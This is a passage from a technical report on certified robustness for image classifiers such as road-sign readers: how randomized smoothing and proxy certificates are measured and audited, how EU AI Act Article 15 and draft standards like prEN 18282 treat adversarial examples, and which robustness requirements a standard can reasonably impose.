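Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where r is the radius and σ the noise level. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. The rule adds one to the number of false approvals and one to the number of images, so with 500 calibration images the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified ones. At a radius of 0.5 the limit falls to 0.41%, and with fewer than 244 calibration images the proxy approves nothing.

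The next table gives results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing: certified and correct | Proxy: approved and correct | Proxy: false approvals, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | None | – |

The proxy needs 51 network runs per image, including the vote, compared with the 2,000 that smoothing used, but it is useful only at small radii. At a radius of 0.14, passing the rejected images on to full smoothing recovers the lost approvals and takes an average of 829 runs per image. The guarantee still holds only on average.

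The 5% is a share of all images, though an assessor could easily misread it as a share of approved ones. At a radius of 0.14 the proxy approves 56% of images, so a 5% rate would allow about 9% of its approvals to be false. The rate of false approvals also varies by class. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, about 6% of approvals were false overall, but the share was 12% for cats and deer and under 4% for ships. These tests appear to count an approval as false whenever full smoothing did not certify the image, so the classifier's answers on some of those images may still be robust.

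The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a supplier has just one. In a CIFAR-10 test at radius zero, Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each. The false-approval rate averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, so it probably exceeded the 5% limit for roughly half of the sets.

The method assumes that unaltered future images resemble the calibration images and that the attacker cannot choose which images arrive. The second assumption can fail for road signs, because an attacker can choose which sign to tamper with. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large data sets or deciding when to run the full certificate. A proxy certificate seems reasonable for those purposes, but a supplier should not count it as a per-image proof.

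### How precise is 62%?

Suppose the supplier correctly certified 620 of 1,000 randomly drawn crops. The usual 95% interval for the certified accuracy on all such crops is

62% ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 62% ± 3 points,

or roughly 59% to 65%. A rival that reports 60% on its own 1,000 crops may have the better network. With 10,000 crops the margin shrinks to about one point. Mangal and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality for this step, which avoids the approximation in the usual formula and gives a wider margin of 4.3 points.

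Randomized smoothing is so slow that researchers often test it on about 1% of ImageNet's validation images. Cohen and colleagues measured 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on 500 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 53%.

The margin is wider if the test set includes repeated video frames of the same signs. It grows to about 9.5 points if the 1,000 crops consist of ten near-identical frames of each of 100 signs. The formula also assumes that the supplier chose the network before seeing the test results. If a supplier tests 20 networks that each have a true certified accuracy of 60%, chance alone could raise the highest measured accuracy to almost 63%.

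For smoothing, the assessor must also allow for false certificates. An error rate of 0.001 over 10,000 images permits about ten on average, which changes the reported percentage by about 0.1 points, far less than the sampling error. Cohen and colleagues call their certified accuracies "approximate" because some certificates may be false, but they found that a stricter calculation made a negligible difference.

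An assessor who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are true can ask for an error rate of one in ten million per image. With 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5, this stricter rate reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.80.

### Certified wrong answers

A certified radius is a distance within which no image gets a different answer from the classifier. Cullen and colleagues object to describing it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If the classifier has read a "speed limit 30" sign correctly, the nearest image with a different answer may be an adversarial example. But if an attacker has already made the classifier read the sign as 80, that nearest image may be one that the classifier reads correctly. Both the correctly read image and the attacked one can receive certificates.

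Certified wrong answers are common even without an attacker. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct, so one certificate in five was for a wrong answer. A supplier who reported 70.1% as certified accuracy would overstate it by 14 percentage points.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that produces certified wrong answers. The attack keeps the change to the image smooth and alters red, green and blue by similar amounts, so the result looks like soft shading, but it does not keep the change within the ℓ2 budget. It adjusts the image until the network gives the same wrong class on a large batch of noisy copies, because smoothing certifies a large radius when the noisy copies agree.

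| Data set, σ = 0.5 | Average radius, unaltered images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.38 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii than the originals. The attack was less successful on ImageNet, perhaps because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there to save computation. A large radius is not reliable evidence that an image is unaltered.

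Mangal and colleagues prove that an image which passes a certificate check in use "is not an adversarial example" if the attacker stayed within the budget. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack exceeds the budget, so it does not contradict the theorem, but a buyer who reads only the theorem's conclusion could easily be misled.

Cullen and colleagues consider the extreme case of a classifier that ignores the image. Suppose it outputs "speed limit 30" with a probability of 75% for every image. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 then gives every image a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. A classifier that always outputs "speed limit 30" is certified at any budget, and if 62% of the test crops showed that sign, its certified accuracy would be 62%.

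### The charge of security theatre

Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They argue that words such as "guarantee" lead users to expect correct answers and protection from every attack, so they may neglect other defences. The paper compares this to differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data, where formal guarantees risk becoming advertising.

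They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is still an improvement. They agree, but think the way people present certificates makes a false sense of security likely. The second is that current methods are meant for specialists, who know the methods' limits. They answer that non-technical managers also rely on the results and may overestimate them.

Mangal and colleagues had already made a stronger case for certificates in 2023. On a labelled test set, certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so certified mistakes do not raise it. As long as changes within the budget preserve each image's true class, certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under attack. No set of attacks can provide such a limit.

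Cullen and colleagues also accept that the usual description of a certificate is accurate when the true class is known. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to certificates attached to live predictions, which have no label to check against, and much less to a figure such as 62% on a labelled test set. They support the prediction about users with argument, not a study of how buyers read certificates, so it is hard to say how common the misunderstanding is.

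The supplier could remove some of the risk with plainer wording, such as "On 62% of our test crops, the classifier gives the right answer, and no change of up to two grey levels per value alters that answer."

### The audit

The assessor should begin by rerunning a sample of the certificates with the supplier's network file, images, software and settings. If 100 randomly chosen certificates all reproduce, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the certificates would fail to reproduce. Smoothing uses new noise each time, so the results for a few borderline images may change. The assessor should also run the verifier on crops that the supplier has never seen. With 300 crops, certified accuracy should usually fall within six or seven percentage points of the reported 62%, since both samples vary by chance.

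The next step is to attack certified images within the stated budget. One confirmed success refutes a deterministic certificate. This check would have quickly exposed the faulty certifier that Tobler and colleagues studied. The network's reported certified accuracy of 98.42% was also a warning sign, because it was implausibly close to the ordinary accuracy of 98.45% for a large budget and a network with no robust training.

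Smoothing allows a few false certificates, so one successful attack is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be for a method that allows none. At an error rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 images should produce at most about one false certificate on average, and five would strongly suggest a fault. To confirm that an attack has changed the vote, the assessor must classify many noisy copies of the altered image. If all the attacks fail, the certificates may still be false.

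The assessor should then run another verifier on the same images. Two sound verifiers may certify different numbers of images, but one should never prove a property that the other refutes with a valid counterexample. If that happens, the assessor has to look for a bug or a rounding problem.

The supplier's verifier also needs testing on cases with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for this purpose, Soundnessbench, which was included in the 2025 verification competition. A simpler test is to request certificates at an ℓ∞ budget of 1, which lets an attacker replace the whole image. If the classifier gives different answers to any two images, every certificate at that budget is false.

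Last, the assessor should check the results for each class, since the overall figure can be good even when the classifier often fails on speed-limit signs, as might be the case in the patch tests by Saxena and colleagues. But 1,000 crops spread over 43 classes leave about 23 per class, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes around 360 crops per class, or more than 15,000 in total. If the supplier cannot collect that many, the assessor can ask for extra crops of the signs that would be most dangerous to misread.

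## What laws and standards ask for now

The law that deals most directly with adversarial examples is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose strictest duties apply to AI systems it classifies as "high-risk". It requires these systems to resist adversarial examples but sets no perturbation budget, minimum accuracy under attack or test method. European standards are meant to supply those details. As of December 2026, the relevant standards are unfinished, and the EU has postponed the duties to late 2027 and 2028.

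### Article 15 of the AI Act

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Paragraphs 4 and 5 give more detail on what can go wrong.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, such as camera noise or a dirty lens. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, so a rule that treats an image as unread when the classifier's prediction isn't certified could count.

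Paragraph 5 requires a system to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ...". The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must take measures "where appropriate" to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. These include adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That description doesn't limit how much an input can be changed, so it includes stickers as well as invisible noise.

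Researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly for accidental faults. A certificate for small pixel changes could serve as evidence under both the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs, because the proof covers those changes whether they come from sensor noise or deliberate tampering.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, examines the difference between "as resilient as possible" and plain "resilient". An authority would probably expect proportionate rather than perfect protection against attackers, because paragraph 5 also requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". On its own, the word "resilient" would seem to impose an absolute duty to resist attackers, which no useful classifier could meet.

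Neither paragraph mentions proofs. Suppose one supplier proves that its classifier is robust on 58% of test images, while another reports that its classifier withstands a set of attacks on 72%. Article 15 gives an authority no way to decide which result is better, or whether either is good enough. Paragraph 2 leaves measurement to future benchmarks, whose development the Commission must encourage.

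Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act extends this to the level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. Buyers should therefore receive some information about robustness, but the Act doesn't specify which attacks, budget or measure providers must use.

### Which image classifiers must comply

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a classifier high-risk. The most important one for images is biometrics, which includes identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories and recognising their emotions.

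Other classifiers are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I. The product must also need an outside conformity assessment because of risks to health or safety.

Products in Section A of Annex I must meet Article 15 itself. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Article 15 isn't one of them. The European Union expects the separate laws for those products to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

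| Image classifier | Where it falls in the Act | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies faces in a crowd | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Sorts skin photographs in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Stops a factory machine when a person comes too close | Annex I, Section B (since July 2026) | Not directly; matching requirements under machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028 |
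| Reads road signs for a car's speed control | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; only through vehicle law |
| Finds the runway for an aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account in aviation rules |
| Sorts holiday photographs | Nowhere | No |

The maker of the road-sign classifier therefore has no direct duty under Article 15, no matter how dangerous a misread sign may be. For Section A products, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it may then limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for the products covered by that law.

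The term "safety component" is also open to interpretation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that only counts finished parts in a factory is not a safety component. But a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider cannot avoid the classification simply by calling a system a convenience feature. A display that shows the driver the current speed limit could be hard to classify. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the time the amendment appeared.

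### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The legislators' reasons included late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

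Systems already on the market before the deadline don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that sells the first unit of a face-recognition system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Retraining can invalidate a mathematical certificate. Whether it also counts as a "significant" change of design under this rule is a legal question, and the answer may depend on how much the system's behaviour changes.

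### How a standard gains legal effect

A technical standard is voluntary, and publishing one does not make it law. In the EU it can still gain legal effect as a harmonised standard, which normally happens in these steps:

1. The Commission formally requests a standard from the European standards organisations.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. For the AI Act this is JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC.
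3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft during a public enquiry.
4. They hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

The last step creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A provider may comply in another way, but it must then show for itself that its system meets all of those requirements.

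The presumption can also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws in Section A let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. If the robustness standard is missing, the manufacturer can't use self-assessment, even if every other standard is ready.

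A high-risk system can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration under that law covers the same requirements. A manufacturer that has secured its software updates but never considered adversarial examples may not be covered. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own rules.

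CEN and CENELEC have shortened their usual procedure to reduce the delay. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures from October 2025 meant to make the key AI standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts took over six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, the bodies can publish it without a formal vote, leaving any comments for the next version. This saves months, but the first edition of a standard could contain faults that national experts have already pointed out.

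### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The standard that matters most for adversarial examples is prEN 18282, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft from May 2026, is meant to support paragraph 5 of Article 15. It defines an adversarial example as an

"input that includes a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input"

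that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The draft's example is artificial noise that misleads an image-recognition system.

The draft's definition is narrower than the Act's wording, which has no size limit. It also doesn't say how to measure size, so "small" has no exact meaning. A sticker, for example, covers a small area but can change individual pixels a lot. This ambiguity seems to matter little, because the draft also defines "model evasion" as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and the clause on countermeasures covers both terms.

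Clause 10.3 of the draft follows the five verbs in Article 15, with one part each for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. In the draft, detection means identifying an attack or an attempted one, and control means limiting its consequences over time. A network trained for certification would fit best under prevention. A rule requiring the system to ignore uncertified images would be closer to control, since it limits the harm when prevention fails.

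Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, covers choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. A weak defence could pass a test that assumes an uninformed attacker.

Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. It shares one page with two other testing clauses and the start of the clause on documentation, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for face recognition, medical images and other uses. Providers will probably have to set and justify many of the thresholds themselves.

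No clause title in the draft refers to mathematical proof. The draft also has no normative references, which are other standards that a user must follow, so a provider could comply without using ISO and IEC's standard on formal methods. Certificates could still be useful evidence, but the main requirements appear to be a risk process, tests and documents.

Two of the draft's four guiding principles limit what a buyer can expect. One of them, Principle 3, lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This seems sensible for certification, since there are many large networks that verifiers cannot handle. But a provider could also use the principle to argue against any technique that is expensive or lowers accuracy, so its effect will depend largely on how strictly assessors judge the justification.

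Under Principle 4, the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A robustness certificate doesn't either, but it specifies the exact limits of its protection.

CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027. The draft's status was then "Not Harmonized", so it gave no presumption of conformity. Even after publication, the standard would give no such presumption until the Commission cited it.

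### The standard on robustness

A separate standard, which is further behind, is meant to cover accidental faults, the subject of paragraph 4. CEN and CENELEC first planned it as part of prEN 18229-2. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists the project as "Accuracy and robustness" in its entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. Work began in September 2025, and the German edition of the draft is dated January 2027.

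DIN also lists a new Part 5, "Robustness", which began on 4 August 2026. It belongs to the same European working group as Part 2, and DIN lists no draft yet. Part 2 still has "robustness" in its title, so it is not clear how the two parts will divide the subject. Makers of medical image classifiers may have to wait for both parts to learn how to demonstrate resistance to noise, blur or poor lighting.

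Part 5 will almost certainly miss its target of late 2026. It could still be ready before the duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, but the December 2027 deadline for biometric systems looks much tighter. Providers of biometric systems may have to prepare for Article 15 without a finished standard on robustness.

### A standard for seeking proofs

Of the published standards discussed here, only ISO/IEC 24029-2 is about proofs. The 23-page document, issued in August 2023, guides developers through describing the network as a mathematical model, writing the requirement as a mathematical statement, and using a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The check can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

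ISO/IEC build the requirement from three concepts:

- The **domain** is the set of possible inputs, described by attributes such as the size of a face or the brightness of a pixel.
- A **stability property** expresses how far the output stays the same when inputs vary over a domain. It can ask whether the variation stays under a fixed threshold, or how large the largest stable domain is.
- A **stability criterion** establishes whether the property holds throughout the domain, not just for a set of examples.

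The two forms of the stability property match two ways of certifying an image. One is to check whether the classifier's answer stays the same for all changes up to a fixed budget, such as 2/255. The other is to find the robust radius, which is how far the image can change before the answer does.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A developer who claims to follow the standard must do everything in the middle column below.

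| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Clearly defined attributes determine the domain. | The description is sufficient for the system's task, the attributes have limits, and the training data represent the data in use. |
| Stability property | Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs states such a property. | Developers use it where the expected behaviour is regular, and not on chaotic systems. |
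| Stability criterion | The criterion defines at least the inputs, the possible outputs and the expected property. | – |
| Comparison of networks | The networks perform the same task, and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. | – |

The specification for the road-sign classifier would meet the requirements for a criterion because it defines the inputs (all crops within 2/255 of a given crop), the outputs (the 43 classes) and the expected property (the answer stays the same). The rule on comparisons would also stop a supplier from comparing its certified accuracy at 2/255 with a rival's at 8/255.

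These requirements make a claim precise, but the standard sets no minimum perturbation budget and no minimum share of images with a proof. A manufacturer could follow the standard, run a verifier on 1,000 crops and get an inconclusive result for every one. It could also obtain proofs for a budget too small to matter.

ISO and IEC describe formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, but acknowledge that they can be hard to scale up. This is right in principle, but current verifiers leave many cases undecided even on small vision transformers.

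The standard has no legal effect in the EU on its own. ISO and IEC prepared it with JTC 21, the committee writing the standards for the AI Act, but a presumption of conformity would require a European version that the Commission cites in the Official Journal.

Part 1 of the series, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness and imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have also started work on a third part about statistical methods, which could be relevant to randomized smoothing and to estimates of certified accuracy from a sample of images.

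### Other guidance, road vehicles and aviation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published NIST AI 100-2 in 2025. It classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, so that people use the same terms. The defences it discusses against adversarial examples include adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. The document is voluntary and has no pass-or-fail criteria.

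EN 304 223, a standard from ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It covers them from design to retirement and requires developers to test a system's security before release. The requirements apply to an organisation's practices and don't set a minimum accuracy for classifiers on altered images. The standard's status as a European Standard (EN) does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

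IEEE 3129, a 2023 standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifies robustness tests for AI-based image recognition services, with indicators for both common corruptions and adversarial attacks. An assessor could use it to report empirical robust accuracy consistently.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It adapts existing vehicle safety rules to components that learn from data, and calls for a documented argument from the manufacturer that the risk is acceptable. A robustness certificate for a road-sign classifier could support one step of that argument. The manufacturer would still have to connect it to the behaviour of the whole car, for example by showing what the car does when the classifier abstains.

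In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks applicants to verify and document that a trained model is stable across its intended operating conditions and robust in adverse ones. This guidance comes closer to asking for a certificate than Article 15 of the EU AI Act does, and formal methods are one way to provide the evidence. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on a process standard for AI in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

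The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account, including Article 15, but it need not copy them word for word.

### What each text demands

| Text | Status | Main demand | Figure for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A result ("resilient"), with suitable measures and a declaration of accuracy | None |
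| prEN 18282 | Draft; publication forecast for January 2027 | A risk process, tests and documents | No size limit in its definition of an adversarial example |
| prEN 18229-2 and Part 5 | One draft and one new project | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023; voluntary | A method for seeking proofs | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published in 2021; voluntary | Nothing; it gives an overview | None |
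| NIST AI 100-2 | Published in 2025; voluntary | Nothing; it supplies terms and guidance | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard; voluntary | A security process that includes tests | None |
| IEEE 3129 | Published in 2023; voluntary | Tests | Indicators to measure |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024; voluntary | A safety process and a documented argument | None |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance from 2024 | Verification and documents | None |
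| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint project of SAE and EUROCAE | A development process | Not settled |

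## Which guarantees a standard can reasonably require

A committee writing a standard for image classifiers has to decide which guarantees to require. Researchers can prove some guarantees that most products cannot meet. Others are easy to meet but do little to stop a car from misreading a sign.

### Five tests for a requirement

A requirement should pass five tests:

1. It states exactly what the product must do.
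2. An outside assessor can check it.
3. Good products can meet it.
4. Meeting it reduces a real harm.
5. A supplier cannot easily meet it with a product that defeats its purpose.

Two rules for writing requirements are already established. ISO/IEC's drafting rules for their own committees (2021) define a requirement by "objectively verifiable criteria" and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Their *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2025) treats requirements for a product separately from the methods for checking them. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) suggest that suppliers provide a software environment in which third parties can rerun the tests. Because AI outputs can vary between runs, they would ask for stable measured properties rather than identical outputs.

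The third test adapts ISO and IEC's rule that standards must reflect the state of the art and market conditions. The fourth adapts a point from *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the brief, standards for the Act should address risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas existing international standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation that uses AI.

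The fifth test and the choice of these five as a set are both a synthesis from past failures. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to meet pollution limits in the laboratory, although they emitted more than 40 times the limit on the road. Makers of truck engines had used a similar trick in the 1990s. A robustness test gives suppliers a similar incentive to design for the test.

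The next table applies the tests to eight candidates.

| Candidate | Exact | Checkable | Attainable | Reduces harm | Hard to meet emptily | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified, disclosed claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Partly | Require |
| Statistical limit on errors in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With fresh test images | Require |
| Minimum accuracy under strong attack | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | With new attacks | Require, with an expiry date |
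| Safe response to abstention or failure | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | With a limit on abstentions | Require |
| Recertification after changes | With listed triggers | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Require |
| Minimum certified accuracy at a small budget | Yes | Yes | On small images | A little | With a limit on errors | Require for some products |
| Proven stability under rotation or brightness changes | Yes | Yes | For small ranges | Partly | Partly | Recommend |
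| Certified resistance to patches | Yes | Yes | Not for speed-limit signs | Yes | With results by class | Require a report, but no minimum |

### Requirements that are ready now

A standard should require a fully specified claim for every classifier sold as robust, because any supplier can publish one, even a supplier whose verifier proved nothing. Disclosure is not enough where a mistake can injure someone. For complex products, ISO/IEC prefer a list of performance data to an exhaustive set of requirements, but they reject this approach for health and safety. A standard could exempt a product that is not sold as robust and does not affect safety, such as a program that sorts holiday photographs.

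The statistical limit on errors has the best case of the eight. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that an assessment needs three things:

- a description of the conditions of use that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from them;
- a minimum performance level that comes from a risk analysis;
- a test on independent random samples that played no part in developing the system.

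Doms and co-authors reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the images would eventually reach the developers. They also rank protection against attackers below this basic test. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which tests and certifies products and so has a commercial interest in compulsory testing. Still, the argument rests on ordinary statistics and would hold whoever made it.

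A standard cannot demand an arbitrarily low error rate. ISO/IEC forbid reliability requirements that no known test can verify in a reasonably short time, and they do not accept a manufacturer's guarantee as a substitute. Classifying about 3,000 signs without an error is enough to show that the error rate is at most 0.1%, but for risks as small as one in a million, the standard has to rely on the rest of the car.

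A minimum accuracy under attack is harder to state exactly. If the standard names every attack, suppliers can build defences that stop only those, but if assessors choose the attacks, two of them may give the same classifier different scores. A reasonable compromise is a fixed list plus at least one attack that the assessor designs for the product. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* already catalogues suitable methods, including FAB and Square Attack from AutoAttack, and rotations and shifts. Because attacks improve, a result should expire after perhaps a year. Repeating the test adds little once certified accuracy at the same perturbation budget is within about one percentage point of accuracy under attack.

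A safe response matters because every useful classifier will sometimes abstain or fail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers systems that tell drivers the speed limit, offers a model. The car must show a warning when the system fails, for example because something blocks the camera. It must show a different signal when the system works but cannot determine the limit, and it must put a question mark beside any assumed limit it displays.

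An attacker can also cause abstentions. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that tampering with 1% of the training data can lower certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points when a hidden trigger appears in the image. The proofs remain sound, but the system then sends nearly every image to its fallback. An assessor should therefore test the fallback with the classifier abstaining on every sign. If a product has no safe fallback, as may be true of an obstacle detector in a fast-moving car, the standard should require a second, independent sensor instead of allowing abstention.

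Recertification is necessary because a proof covers one exact function. Repeating every test after every update could be too expensive, so Bisconti and Galisai recommend writing a rule in advance that states which changes trigger a new evaluation. For a certificate, those changes should include new weights, a new number format and new image processing. The supplier could avoid recertification by proving that the old and new programs return identical outputs, or that the difference is too small to change any certified answer.

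### Requirements that depend on the product

A minimum certified accuracy easily passes the first two tests. It is attainable on small images, where the best CIFAR-10 classifiers certify about two-thirds of images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for full-size photographs. The benefit is also modest, because the guarantee covers noise, compression and subtle tampering but not stickers.

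A standard for one product with small images could include such a minimum, but a general standard for all classifiers should not unless networks reach similar figures on full-size images with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The committee could drop the minimum for a product if measurements showed that changes of this size almost never cause errors in it.

A classifier can be proven stable when an image is rotated, a change that is easy to connect to a real cause such as a bent signpost or a badly fitted camera. A standard can state the range of rotation in degrees, and an assessor can repeat the proof. But the proof covers a rotation formula applied to a stored image, not what a camera records of a tilted or shaded sign.

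For now, a standard should recommend these proofs and require tests with real tilted and shaded signs. It could make the proofs compulsory once it is known how far the formula's images differ from the camera's, and whether several products can pass with that difference included in the perturbation set.

Patches are closest to what vandals and researchers do to signs, but certified results are weakest where they matter most. The best certified accuracy on German signs was 60.0% overall, which would be possible even if accuracy on speed-limit signs were zero. A high minimum for overall accuracy would exclude every product, while suppliers could meet a low one on the easy signs alone. Suppliers should instead report certified accuracy for each class of sign. A minimum would become reasonable if certified accuracy on speed-limit signs reached a useful level against more than one sticker. If a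 car can safely ignore a suspicious sign, it could also meet a weaker requirement today, that the classifier either identifies the sign correctly or raises an alarm.

### The dispute over fixed numbers

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it makes products comparable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that a network can look more robust under one measure than under another. Researchers often compare accuracy on unaltered and altered images and treat a smaller gap as better. Suppose one classifier drops from 96% to 76% under attack and another from 60% to 50%. The second has half the gap and so looks twice as robust, although it gets half of the attacked images wrong. A supplier free to choose its own measure could use this gap. Nessler and colleagues add that without a minimum threshold, test results do not support a clear conclusion.

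A certified threshold also spares the regulator an arms race, because a better attack cannot overturn a sound proof.

One objection is that the threshold could make ordinary driving less safe, because training for certification usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If accuracy fell by one percentage point, a car that passes 10,000 signs a year would misread about 100 more of them, even without an attacker. A limit on ordinary errors prevents suppliers from sacrificing that accuracy to meet the threshold. If no product can meet both limits, the certified threshold is too high, and the committee should lower or remove it.

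If the standard sets an ℓ∞ budget, suppliers will train for it and may neglect stickers and tilted signs. Cullen and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the certified measure and the attacker's measure can create unfounded confidence. Tests on real roads reduce this problem but do not remove it. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, regulators caught Volkswagen only after a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. The article concludes that this performance standard needed much closer enforcement, not that governments should give up such standards.

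Another concern is that a numerical threshold will become outdated. Randomized smoothing gained about 22 points of certified accuracy on ImageNet between 2019 and 2022, so a threshold that was ambitious in 2019 would have been easy to meet by 2022. A fixed review date mostly solves this problem, as does ISO/IEC's rule that standards should prescribe performance instead of design wherever possible. In ISO/IEC's example, a standard should state how much load a table must bear, not that it needs four wooden legs. A robustness standard should likewise set a certified accuracy and let the supplier choose the network and verifier.

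Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue more broadly that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to set limits in advance. This is convincing for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, but much less so for a classifier with 43 possible answers. They themselves accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as AI-assisted braking in a car.

The last objection is that buyers may read a pass as proof of safety against every attack. A product label that lists the covered changes and states that stickers are not among them would help. Some buyers may never read the label, which is a reason to keep the word "certified" out of advertising.

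### Letting the provider set the level

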